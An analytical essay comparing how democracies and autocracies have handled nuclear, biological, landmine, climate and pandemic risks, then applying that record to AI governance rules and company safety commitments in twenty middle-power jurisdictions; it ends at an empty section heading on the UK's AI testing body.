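The United States, a democracy, built the first nuclear weapons and is still the only state to have used them in war. It developed the bomb in secret during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help, and dropped two on Japanese cities in August 1945. Most members of Congress did not know what they were funding, and newspapers kept quiet at the government's request, so neither acted as a check. Voters might not have objected anyway. A Gallup poll that August found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings.

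Ten states have built nuclear weapons. The United States, the UK, France, Israel and India were democracies when they did so. The Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and North Korea were autocracies, and South Africa held elections that excluded its black majority. This count is a poor guide to how likely each kind of state is to try to build them, since rich democracies had more of the scientists and industry needed to succeed.

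Several statistical studies found that regime type made little difference to whether a state sought nuclear weapons. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) argued that these studies had missed a difference among autocracies. In a personalist dictatorship, one leader dominates the army, the ruling party and the bureaucracy, as Saddam Hussein did in Iraq. In other autocracies, a party or a group of officers can block or remove the leader. Way and Weeks scored regimes on eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. By this measure, Stalin and Mao were personalist rulers, but Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin were not.

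Way and Weeks compared almost 190 countries between 1946 and 2009. They ran their tests on two lists of dates for when nuclear programmes began, one by Singh and Way and the other by Jo and Gartzke, because researchers disagree about some of the dates.

| Result | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years in which personalist regimes pursued the bomb | 7.0% | 5.4% |
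| Share of years in which all other regimes did | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of pursuit in personalist regimes, relative to others, with controls | 4.95 | 6.11 |
| Yearly chance of starting a programme, relative to others | 2.49 | 2.39 |

The model in the third row controls for the number of neighbouring states, military and industrial resources, and income, and it leaves out economies too small to support a programme. The last row covers only the decision to start a programme, because an incompetent dictatorship can inflate its count of years by spending decades on one that never produces a bomb. Autocracies without a dominant leader did not differ significantly from democracies.

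Way and Weeks suggest that personalist rulers want nuclear weapons to protect themselves as well as their countries. Such a ruler fears foreign intervention, but a conventional army strong enough to deter it could also overthrow him. A nuclear programme deters foreigners and puts military power in the hands of scientists, who are less likely than generals to stage a coup. He also has fewer colleagues who can object to the expense or the sanctions.

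The finding depends on few events, with 17 programme starts on one list and 15 on the other. The effect on starting a programme is significant only at the 10 per cent level in some versions of the test. The link with pursuit holds when Way and Weeks leave out North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Libya one at a time. But their main tests exclude the United States, the only country that has used the bomb, because their data begin in 1946 and those tests drop each state once it has the bomb.

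Both democracies and autocracies have also abandoned efforts to develop nuclear weapons. Sweden and Switzerland, both democracies, explored them for more than twenty years after 1945 and then stopped. South Korea and Taiwan, then autocracies, ended their programmes in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, which protected them. Their alliances with the United States explain those two decisions better than regime type does.

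### Biological weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union behaved very differently over biological weapons. President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive programme. The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. Britain, which had already given up its own weapons, proposed an international ban, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. American and Soviet negotiators had removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection, so the treaty's members had no reliable way to detect violations.

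The Soviet Union cheated from the start. At the end of 1971 its Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, calls the programme by far the largest ever undertaken. According to Leitenberg, it grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war.

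The United States and the Soviet Union both had large nuclear arsenals, so neither needed biological weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers used this as an argument for giving up biological weapons. They also reasoned that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Either country could have stopped with little loss to its security, so a difference in military need is a weak explanation for why only the United States did. The Soviet programme can't be put down to the whim of a single dictator either, because the country had a collective party leadership in the 1970s, and Leitenberg attributes the programme's survival to a small circle of senior scientists, military officers and defence officials.

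The free press contributed to the American decision, but late. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas test, and news coverage and congressional questions drew attention to biological weapons as well as chemical ones. By then the biological programme was 25 years old. In 1950 the navy had sprayed bacteria it believed harmless over San Francisco, and residents did not find out until the 1970s. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order.

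Soviet institutions gave outsiders far fewer ways to find out about the country's biological weapons programme. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed the Soviet government on as many as fifteen occasions to close it. According to Leitenberg, Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed.

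Elections did not fully open the programme to scrutiny either. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first elected president, admitted to the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who had run it in their jobs. Talks on inspecting the military laboratories collapsed in 1996. By then, defectors and scientists had described the ostensibly civilian work. The weapons specialist Raymond Zilinskas pointed out, however, that the larger military part had operated in strict secrecy.

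American deception may have enlarged the Soviet programme. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. Other parts of the government learned of this only in 1971, when they stopped it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas argued in a history of the Soviet programme that such false beliefs may have greatly increased anthrax production (*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012). Leitenberg later told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Even if he is right, the episode weakens the argument that other states can rely on a democracy's public promises, because two American agencies secretly contradicted one.

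### Landmines and cluster munitions

The landmine ban is the best precedent for middle powers setting rules without the great powers. United Nations talks had produced only weak limits, partly because they required consensus, which let any military power block a ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Austria drafted the text, Norway hosted the final negotiations, and an international coalition of campaign groups supplied evidence and publicity. The negotiating rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, so no single government had a veto. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

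Norway used the same approach for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and often leave unexploded ones behind. It began negotiations outside the UN in February 2007, and 107 states agreed on a ban in Dublin 15 months later.

Democracies and autocracies were on both sides of the bans. The United States, India, Israel and South Korea stayed out of the landmine treaty, as did China, Russia and Iran. American negotiators had asked for an exception for the border between the two Koreas, but the other governments refused. India had mines along its border with Pakistan. Finland, a liberal democracy with a long Russian border, waited until 2012 to join. Belarus, Qatar and Algeria joined, while Singapore and the United Arab Emirates never did.

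Canada and Norway gave up a weapon that neither much needed, so their signatures are weak evidence that they acted for the common good, although the diplomatic effort was considerable. Britain's decision to join the treaty banning cluster munitions is better evidence. The UK had used them in Kosovo and Iraq, and its armed forces wanted to keep some of them, but it later destroyed tens of millions of the small bombs they contained. But the treaty's definition exempted some advanced weapons that European armies wanted to keep, including a German artillery shell.

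Treaty membership was also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Greece, Turkey and Belarus, which had very different governments, all missed their 2008 deadlines for destroying stockpiled mines. The United States did not sign, but it used almost no anti-personnel mines in the 25 years after the treaty and paid for more mine clearance than any other country.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some members of the landmine treaty had more to lose by giving up the weapons, though their political systems had changed little. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all democracies that had accepted the ban when the threat seemed lower, gave notice that they would leave. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty that year. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the landmine treaty, so the greater risk did not make leaving inevitable. But it led five democracies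 to change their policy within a few years, which suggests that their earlier restraint depended heavily on how little security they thought they were giving up.

### Climate change

Cutting emissions costs a country money, while most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future generations. Climate policy is therefore a better test of whether a state will act for the good of others than a ban on a weapon it doesn't need. Bättig and Bernauer (2009), in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004 to see whether democracies promised more action on climate change and whether they took more.

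They scored each country's political commitment from 0 to 1, based on how quickly it ratified the UN climate convention and its 1997 Kyoto Protocol and whether it submitted its national reports and paid its dues on time. They measured conduct separately, by the level and growth of emissions. A selection of their figures shows that commitment and conduct were only loosely related.

| Country | Commitment score | Average yearly change in greenhouse gas emissions per person, 1990–2004 |
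|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.95 | −0.6% |
| Germany | 0.85 | −1.3% |
| Norway | 0.83 | +1.8% |
| China | 0.65 | +4.4% |
| Japan | 0.65 | +0.8% |
| United States | 0.63 | +0.1% |
| India | 0.60 | +2.9% |
| North Korea | 0.52 | −4.6% |

Norway made stronger commitments than Japan, but its emissions per person grew more than twice as fast. North Korea's emissions per person fell fastest because its economy collapsed. China scored slightly higher than the United States on commitment, but the Kyoto Protocol set no emissions limit for developing countries, so ratifying it required very little of China.

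Across all the countries, more democratic ones made stronger commitments, even after controls for income, trade, exposure to climate change and earlier emissions. A move from China's level of democracy to Canada's raised the commitment score by 19 per cent but improved the score for emission levels by only 6 per cent. Democracy had no significant effect on the growth of carbon dioxide emissions. On a broader index of emissions relative to income, democracies did significantly worse, although Bättig and Bernauer warn that fossil fuel production dominates that result.

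They also subtracted each country's commitment score from its emissions score, and found that the gap between what countries promised and what they did was wider in rich countries and in democracies. A democracy that promises more than an autocracy and performs about as well will have a wider gap without having polluted more. But the finding does mean that a list of signed agreements overstates how differently democracies behave.

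Transport may explain part of the gap. Democracies did worse at limiting transport emissions, though that result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Bättig and Bernauer suggest that elected governments find it harder to restrict people's freedom to travel. If so, voters could block restrictions that burden them even if they had supported the original promise.

Canada, which had led the campaign against landmines, ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, let its emissions rise far above its target, and announced its withdrawal in 2011. It had less to give up by banning landmines than by limiting emissions from Alberta's oil sands.

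Genovese (2014) offers a theory of why democracies differ so much. When the important lobbies care mainly about domestic costs, an elected government faces conflicting pressure from them and from foreign governments that want it to cooperate, and cooperation is politically harder for it than for an autocracy. When the lobbies gain from international cooperation, they make it easier for the government to act, and a democracy cooperates more than an autocracy would. In this theory, democracy magnifies the influence of whichever industries are organised. *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change* (2020) also stresses that democracies vary widely in their emissions, and notes that earlier research had left much of this variation unexplained.

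Bättig and Bernauer's data end in 2004, before most countries had serious climate policies. The researchers expected democracies to do better over time because people in democracies worry more about the climate. British emissions have since fallen much further. China has become the largest emitter and the largest builder of solar and wind power.

### The COVID-19 pandemic

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tested whether well-prepared countries coped best with COVID-19 and whether democracies or autocracies had an advantage. They used estimates of infections and deaths in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They first adjusted infection rates for differences in income, altitude, population density, seasonal risk and likely past exposure to related viruses. They then compared the adjusted rates with 28 measures of preparedness,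 health care, government and society, one at a time. Because some of these comparisons would look significant by chance, they set a strict threshold for statistical significance.

Countries where people trusted each other and their government had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. If the links are causal, raising trust in other people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections worldwide (range 24 to 51 per cent), and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13 per cent. Electoral democracy had no significant association with infections or with the share of infected people who died. Neither did preparedness scores or the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness.

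Some examples fit this result well. Iceland, a democracy, and Singapore, an electoral autocracy, both largely prevented infections and deaths. Taiwan and Vietnam, which have very different political systems, both had few infections but a high death rate among the infected.

The results only partly support governance quality as an explanation. Low corruption predicted fewer infections, but a general rating of effective administration did not. The study compares whole countries and cannot establish causes, and even the background factors left about 60 per cent of the variation in infections unexplained. It also ends before the Omicron variant emerged and before China abandoned its strict controls in late 2022. China's estimated rate up to September 2021 was 1 infection per 1,000 people, compared with a global average of 433.

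The review *COVID-19 and democracy* shows that other research is mixed. One study it lists, of 185 countries, found that democracy reduced the spread of the virus in rich countries but increased it in poor ones. Another, by Annaka, found that countries with more transparent data reported more deaths, and that this link was more consistent than any with regime type. As with records of AI incidents, openness can make a country look worse. But openness needs administrative capacity as well as political will. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that countries with more effective governments had more complete data.

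Official secrecy about Covid-19 did the most harm early in the outbreak. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness, and Chinese officials were slow to acknowledge that it spread between people. A freer press might have given other countries more time to prepare. Comparing national infection rates cannot measure this harm, because it affected every country.

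Once companies had developed Covid-19 vaccines, rich democracies put their own citizens first. Canada reserved enough doses to vaccinate its population several times over. In January 2021 the head of the World Health Organization, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that 49 richer countries had given more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest had given 25 doses in total. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that. India, an important supplier to the scheme, held back exports in spring 2021 when infections surged at home.

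Rich autocracies with access to vaccines, such as the United Arab Emirates, also vaccinated their own people early. China exported more than a billion doses in 2021, mostly through sales, when it had very few infections of its own. Western governments donated hundreds of millions of doses after most of their own adults had been able to get one. Selectorate theory would predict this sequence for democracies whose voters care little about foreigners.

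Domestic drug industries also influenced some governments' positions on vaccine patents. India and South Africa proposed suspending the patents so that more countries could make vaccines. Germany, the home of the vaccine developer BioNTech, opposed this, as did Switzerland and the UK, which have large drug companies. The United States backed a suspension for vaccines in May 2021, even though Pfizer and Moderna are American.

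### Regime type, governance and stake

The clearest effect of democratic institutions was to make it easier for outsiders to discover misconduct. The CIA's toxin and the Soviet weapons programme both violated official promises, but Congress uncovered the toxin, while the Soviet programme was revealed only through a defector. Democracy was also associated with more formal climate commitments. The history of nuclear weapons suggests a different divide, between unconstrained dictators and all other leaders, so a prediction about autocracies in general would be too broad.

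The best evidence that the quality of governance matters comes from the pandemic, when corruption and trust were linked to how well countries did, though trust reflects a society as much as its government. Differences in how much governments had at stake appear in almost every case. Governments readily accepted limits on technologies they could do without, but democracies resisted or abandoned limits when they faced a hostile neighbour, had a large oil industry or were short of vaccines.

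A reasonable starting assumption is therefore that democracies will sign more AI agreements than autocracies, and that outsiders will learn sooner when a democracy breaks one. The assumed advantage should be much smaller when it comes to giving up something valuable for the sake of foreigners. The best reason to assume any advantage there is the American renunciation of biological weapons, but that was a single decision, about a weapon the government's own advisers thought it could do without.

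### How far the record applies to private AI companies

Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, and companies such as DuPont worked on them as contractors. A head of government could start or stop the work. Private companies decide when to train a more powerful AI model, using money from investors and customers, so a ruler's motives are a less direct guide to what a country will build. Way and Weeks's argument applies better to how rulers use finished systems. A dictator who fears his generals might welcome AI that lets him depend on fewer people, just as he might welcome a bomb that scientists control.

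Limits on biological weapons and on AI are both hard to verify, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons and the same computers can train harmless or dangerous models. Large data centres are easier to see than fermenters, but seeing the building does not reveal what the computers are doing. Employees are therefore important witnesses in both cases. Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme with an order because the government ran it, but a president trying to stop a private AI project would usually need legal authority, and the company could challenge the decision in court.

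The landmine treaty is a limited guide to governing AI. Armies were the main customers for mines, so governments could shrink the market by no longer buying them, but AI companies have many customers besides governments. A partial ban on mines also protects people in the countries that observe it, even if Russia and the United States stay out. A ban on dangerous AI would protect its members much less if the countries that host the leading companies did not join, because a system that escaped control there could cause harm anywhere. The treaty's voting rules are easier to copy, and middle powers could use them to set standards for the AI they buy or deploy.

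Trust helped countries limit COVID-19 partly by making millions of people more willing to change their behaviour. Restraining frontier AI depends on a few companies, so public trust may matter less and officials' resistance to corruption may matter more. Vaccines are a closer parallel for access to AI, because private companies developed them with public support and governments then competed for the supply. If advanced AI were similarly scarce, the record suggests rich states would secure it for their own citizens before sharing it.

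Climate policy is the closest parallel to AI regulation. Private companies cause much of the harm, their customers enjoy the product, and a government that imposes limits alone may lose business to other countries. AI should be easier to regulate in one respect, because far fewer companies train frontier models than burn fossil fuels. But a country with only one or two leading AI companies may protect them more than it would any single power station.

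## AI rules and company commitments in twenty middle powers

Laws and published promises are easy to count, so researchers can compare many countries to test whether democracies make more formal commitments on AI than autocracies.

The first comparisons of this kind used national AI strategies, which set out governments' plans for the technology. Two of them predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest. In *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022) sorted 1,829 policy measures from the strategies of 22 countries and the EU. They examined whether each government mainly funded AI, regulated it, left it to the market or encouraged companies to regulate themselves, and separately recorded how much responsibility it took for AI's effects on society. They found little relationship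 between a government's approach and the responsibility it took, so governments that intervened heavily were not predictably more responsible than those that intervened little. They did not test whether regime type made a difference.

*The politics of AI* (Filgueiras, 2022) compared regimes in 30 developing countries and found that authoritarian ones achieved better results in developing AI. This result has little bearing on responsibility, because a reckless government can also succeed at building a technology.

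### How the comparison of twenty jurisdictions works

In August 2026, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues published *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the EU for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models. They defined a middle power by its place in the AI industry, so none of the twenty hosted a company that had trained a model with 10^26 or more computing operations, California's threshold for a frontier model.

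The researchers chose the countries for regional spread and partly because they could read the languages. They warn that the sample does not represent all middle powers. It includes only a few autocracies and leaves out countries such as Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Vietnam.

The study covers 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. A provision is usually one section of a law or document. The study classifies each one by area, legal force and who must obey it. The four areas cover successive stages of a risk, from before a model's release until after the model has caused harm.

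| Area | What counts | A common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | A duty to assess risks that could disrupt a whole sector or society | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to share the assessment with a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | A duty to test a model or system, or to check claims about it | Only 6 of 136 provisions are in binding law |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | A ban on a use, capability or outcome, or a duty to watch for serious incidents | 56 per cent of the 127 prohibitions name no way of noticing a breach |
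| Serious incident reporting | A duty to notify someone after deaths or comparable harm | Only 3 of 27 provisions have both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

Schwab and colleagues recorded a "confirmed absence" when they had searched every relevant ministry, regulator and statute database in a country and found nothing on a given topic. Most surveys of AI policy list only what exists, so a country that has no rule looks the same as one that nobody checked. Outside experts checked the team's findings for each country. The team recorded 205 confirmed absences, 78 of them for incident reporting. A confirmed absence is still weaker evidence than a rule that anyone can read, especially where the documents were in Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean, which the team read with the help of AI translation.

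The researchers left out defence and national security. Many AI laws exempt the armed forces, and governments often keep military rules secret, so a rule that seems to be missing might be unpublished. The exclusion is sensible, but it removes the field in which, according to selectorate theory, democratic leaders have the strongest reason to disregard foreigners. A country could do well in this comparison while putting no limits on AI in its army or intelligence services.

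### Many rules, few obligations

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on whether Taiwan has rules on evaluation, and if it has none, the count drops to fifteen. The sixteen also include Chile, whose only provisions are in a bill that has not passed. South Africa has no provisions in any area, and its government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026.

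Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are binding. Three-quarters of these come from the EU (26), Brazil (18), the UK (12) and South Korea (8). All four are democratic, which at first seems to support the belief that democracies regulate AI more responsibly.

That support is much weaker given what the provisions require. All twelve British provisions are in laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models. Brazil's apply to courts that use AI and people who distribute synthetic campaign material, among others. The counts also depend on how legislators divide a law into sections, since each section usually counts once.

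Binding duties on the companies that build models are much rarer. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations, but in a more detailed passage they count one article of South Korea's 2025 AI law as such a requirement. South Korea also legally requires developers to assess and manage risk.

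Even if South Korea counts, two democratic adopters are very weak evidence that regime type matters. Three of the twenty jurisdictions are clearly autocracies by V-Dem's measure, so if two of the twenty adopted such duties at random, there would be a 72 per cent chance that neither was an autocracy.

Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report a serious AI incident. Ten jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, have no reporting duty of their own. Eleven jurisdictions have set up bodies that can evaluate AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

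In the EU, Brazil, the UK and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. Voters can recognise these harms, and existing laws already covered them in some form. Few countries prohibit anything related to loss of control, where people cannot reliably correct or shut down an AI system. Most of the prohibitions on that subject come from the United Arab Emirates, mainly in unenforceable ethics documents. This fits the prediction that elected governments act on visible harms at home before distant risks that they share with the world. The Emirati prohibitions are weak evidence against it, because a government gives up almost nothing by adopting a principle that nobody can enforce.

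Governments can also put more pressure on companies than their binding rules suggest. Japan has no binding provision, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that people there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Another expert said that a bank in the United Arab Emirates risks its licence if it ignores the central bank's AI guidance, which is not law. Counting binding rules may therefore make both countries look more permissive than they are. The researchers coded texts, so their data cannot show how often guidance works this way or whether companies obey the laws that do bind them.

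### Sorting the countries by regime type

The next table combines these results with the V-Dem and Freedom House classifications. The number of areas includes areas covered by guidance, strategies and unpassed bills as well as laws. V-Dem's data put Kenya and Nigeria close to the line between electoral democracy and electoral autocracy, so the table lists them separately.

| Jurisdiction | V-Dem group | Freedom House status | Areas covered | Binding provisions |
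|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Not rated | Not rated | 4 | 26 |
| Brazil | Democracy | Free | 4 | 18 |
| United Kingdom | Democracy | Free | 4 | 12 |
| South Korea | Democracy | Free | 4 | 8 |
| Australia | Democracy | Free | 4 | At least 1 |
| Singapore | Autocracy | Partly Free | 4 | At least 1 |
| India | Autocracy | Partly Free | 4 | 1 |
| Japan | Democracy | Free | 4 | 0 |
| Kenya | Near the line | Partly Free | 4 | 0 |
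| France | Democracy | Free | 4 (3 without EU law) | EU law only |
| Germany | Democracy | Free | 4 (2 without EU law) | EU law only |
| Canada | Democracy | Free | 3 | At least 1 |
| Taiwan | Democracy | Free | 3 or 2 | At least 1 |
| Israel | Democracy | Free | 3 | 0 |
| United Arab Emirates | Autocracy | Not Free | 3 | 2, in a Dubai financial zone |
| Chile | Democracy | Free | 3 (bill only) | 0 |
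| Nigeria | Near the line | Partly Free | 2 (bill only) | 0 |
| Peru | Democracy | Partly Free | 1 | At least 1 |
| Switzerland | Democracy | Free | 1 | 0 |
| South Africa | Democracy | Free | 0 | 0 |

Australia, Canada, Peru, Singapore and Taiwan have 18 binding provisions between them. The following table compares the groups. It leaves out the EU, which has no rating in either index, but counts EU law for France and Germany. It also counts Taiwan as covering three areas and does not count the Dubai rules as national law.

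| Group | Countries | Cover at least three areas | Have binding national or EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem: democracies | 14 | 11 (79%) | 9 (64%) |
| V-Dem: near the line | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| V-Dem: autocracies | 3 | 3 (100%) | 2 (67%) |
| Freedom House: Free | 13 | 11 (85%) | 8 (62%) |
| Freedom House: Partly Free | 5 | 3 (60%) | 3 (60%) |
| Freedom House: Not Free | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether democracies or autocracies have broader AI rules depends on the index used to classify them. Autocracies cover more areas than democracies under V-Dem's classification, but Free countries cover more than Partly Free ones under Freedom House's. The result reverses because Freedom House puts Peru and Nigeria, which cover few areas, in the same group as India and Singapore, which cover all four. Under EIU's labels, only the United Arab Emirates would remain in the autocratic group.

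Under both indices, the groups with more than one or two members are almost level on binding rules. Removing EU law would make the democracies look worse, since France and Germany have no binding provisions of their own. The distinction between liberal and electoral democracies doesn't explain which countries have binding rules either. France and Japan, in V-Dem's top category, have no binding domestic provisions, while the UK and Canada, one category lower, have some.

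These percentages only illustrate the problem, because a change in one country's rules would move the figure for V-Dem's autocracies by 33 percentage points. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are also unusual autocracies, with large or wealthy economies and a strong interest in AI. A sample with more typical autocracies might show a clear democratic advantage. The comparison still shows that many democracies have done little to regulate general-purpose AI, and that some autocracies have rules as broad as those of most democracies.

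### Wealth and domestic industry

Wealth explains these rules no better than regime type does. Switzerland is one of the world's richest countries but has only one relevant document, which is not binding. Brazil is much poorer and has the most binding provisions in the sample. The quality of a country's governance doesn't easily explain the rules either, since Switzerland has a reputation for good administration. An expert reviewer suggested that Switzerland has not acted because it relies on the EU's AI Act, which also applies to companies outside the EU. If so, Switzerland may benefit from other countries' rules without the work of making its own.

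Some of the evidence fits the idea that a country's stake in the AI industry influences how strictly it regulates AI. Schwab and colleagues note that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding bills in the sample, while countries with more developed AI industries tend to prefer voluntary rules. But a draft bill commits a country to little, whatever the drafters' motives. None of the four bills has passed, and two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

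South Korea has both a substantial AI industry and a binding law, but the law's strictest category did not yet apply to any South Korean developer by July 2026. That category covers only models trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet two further tests, and no company in any of the twenty jurisdictions had trained such a model. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of that level, so European companies are more likely to have to comply with its rules for such models.

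### The companies that signed in Seoul

Schwab and colleagues also excluded voluntary promises by companies. The most important of these date from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty companies eventually signed, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Each agreed to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below that level. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also promised to publish a safety framework explaining how they would do this by the time of the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

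Six of the signatories are based outside the United States and China. Mistral is French, Cohere is Canadian, and Naver and Samsung are South Korean. G42, a technology group, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed research centre, are both in Abu Dhabi.

| Company | Country | Safety framework | Independent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Published by March 2025 | 24% (SaferAI) |
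| Naver | South Korea | Published in 2024 | 10% (SaferAI) |
| Cohere | Canada | Published by March 2025 | 8% (SaferAI) |
| Samsung | South Korea | Covers AI on its devices only | None |
| Mistral | France | None by June 2026 | F, or 0.33 out of 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | None by December 2025 | None |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dates Naver's safety framework to 2024. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists Naver, G42 and Cohere among the companies that have published such frameworks. It had counted twelve by March 2025 (METR, 2025). METR treats Samsung's document as similar to the others but leaves it out of the main group.

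The ratings of the three published frameworks come from SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include whether a company sets a maximum acceptable risk and whether anyone independent of management audits its decisions. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, for the American company Anthropic, was 34 per cent.

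Cohere came last and Naver second from last. Cohere's framework excludes the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, on the grounds that research on these dangers is immature. G42, a company from a closed autocracy, came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, and SaferAI's founder, Campos (2025), says in *The EU Code of Practice* that his organisation co-wrote it. A framework drafted with the raters' help is likely to meet more of their criteria, so the score is weak evidence that G42 is more careful than its competitors.

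The scores also measure only what companies have published. A company could score well by making detailed promises that it then ignores, or score badly because it keeps good internal procedures private.

Mistral's rating comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on matters such as testing, governance and openness, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Mistral came last, below the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and Mistral did not answer its questionnaire, which may have made its practices look worse. However, Mistral's failure to publish the framework it promised in Seoul does not depend on the experts' judgement.

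Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. That could give regulators information that the public lacks. The code is voluntary, like the promise Mistral made in Seoul, but it helps companies show that they comply with a binding law. Mistral therefore has a stronger commercial reason to follow the code than it had for keeping its Seoul promise.

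Sorting all twenty signatories by where they are based gives a better view of the possible role of regime type.

| Base | Signatories | Published a full safety framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| Middle-power democracies | 4 | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 0 |

The American and Chinese rows fit the belief that companies in democracies are more open about safety. But the difference could also arise because the American group includes several of the companies closest to the frontier, which face more pressure to explain how they handle severe risks. Among the middle powers, half the companies from democracies and half of those from the United Arab Emirates had kept their promise. The numbers are far too small to show that the two kinds of country are alike, but they give no reason to expect a company to behave better just because it is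 based in a democratic middle power.

### Rankings that already count democracy

Some international rankings of responsible AI count democracy as part of responsibility, so their scores will correlate with regime type even if democracies' AI policies are no better. This makes those rankings less useful for comparing democracies with autocracies, although they seem to offer an easier test because they cover more countries and give each a single score.

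Schwab and colleagues built a score that illustrates the problem, although they used it only to check that their sample covered a wide range of countries. One of its six parts combines up to seven measures of "democracy and AI governance infrastructure". These include the presence of an AI law and a regulator, as well as two indices that assess AI policy together with democratic values or institutions.

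Suppose a democracy and an autocracy have identical AI laws, regulators and technical capacity. Both score 6 out of 10 on five of the seven measures, but on the two democracy-related indices the democracy scores 9 and the autocracy scores 2. The democracy's average is then (5 × 6 + 2 × 9) / 7, or about 6.9, and the autocracy's is (5 × 6 + 2 × 2) / 7, or about 4.9. The democracy appears two points more responsible entirely because of the two indices.

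South Africa's actual score on this part is 6.52, although it has no rules on general-purpose AI in any of the four areas. Brazil gets 4.84 despite having the most binding provisions of any country in the sample, and India gets 4.64 despite covering all four areas. Democracy is only one possible reason for these differences, because the measures also include corruption and general readiness for AI. Including corruption creates a second problem because it builds governance quality into the score as well. A researcher would need to recalculate the scores from AI policies alone before using such a ranking to compare democracies with autocracies.

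## The United Kingdom and Canada: safety leadership without a binding law

In 2023 Britain set up a government body to test AI models, most of them built abroad, and to share what it learned with other countries. This may be the most useful thing a middle power has done for AI safety, though counts of laws leave it out. It is also the best example for people who believe that democratic middle powers will act responsibly over AI, since no law required it and most of the people who benefit can't vote in British elections.

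### A public laboratory for frontier models

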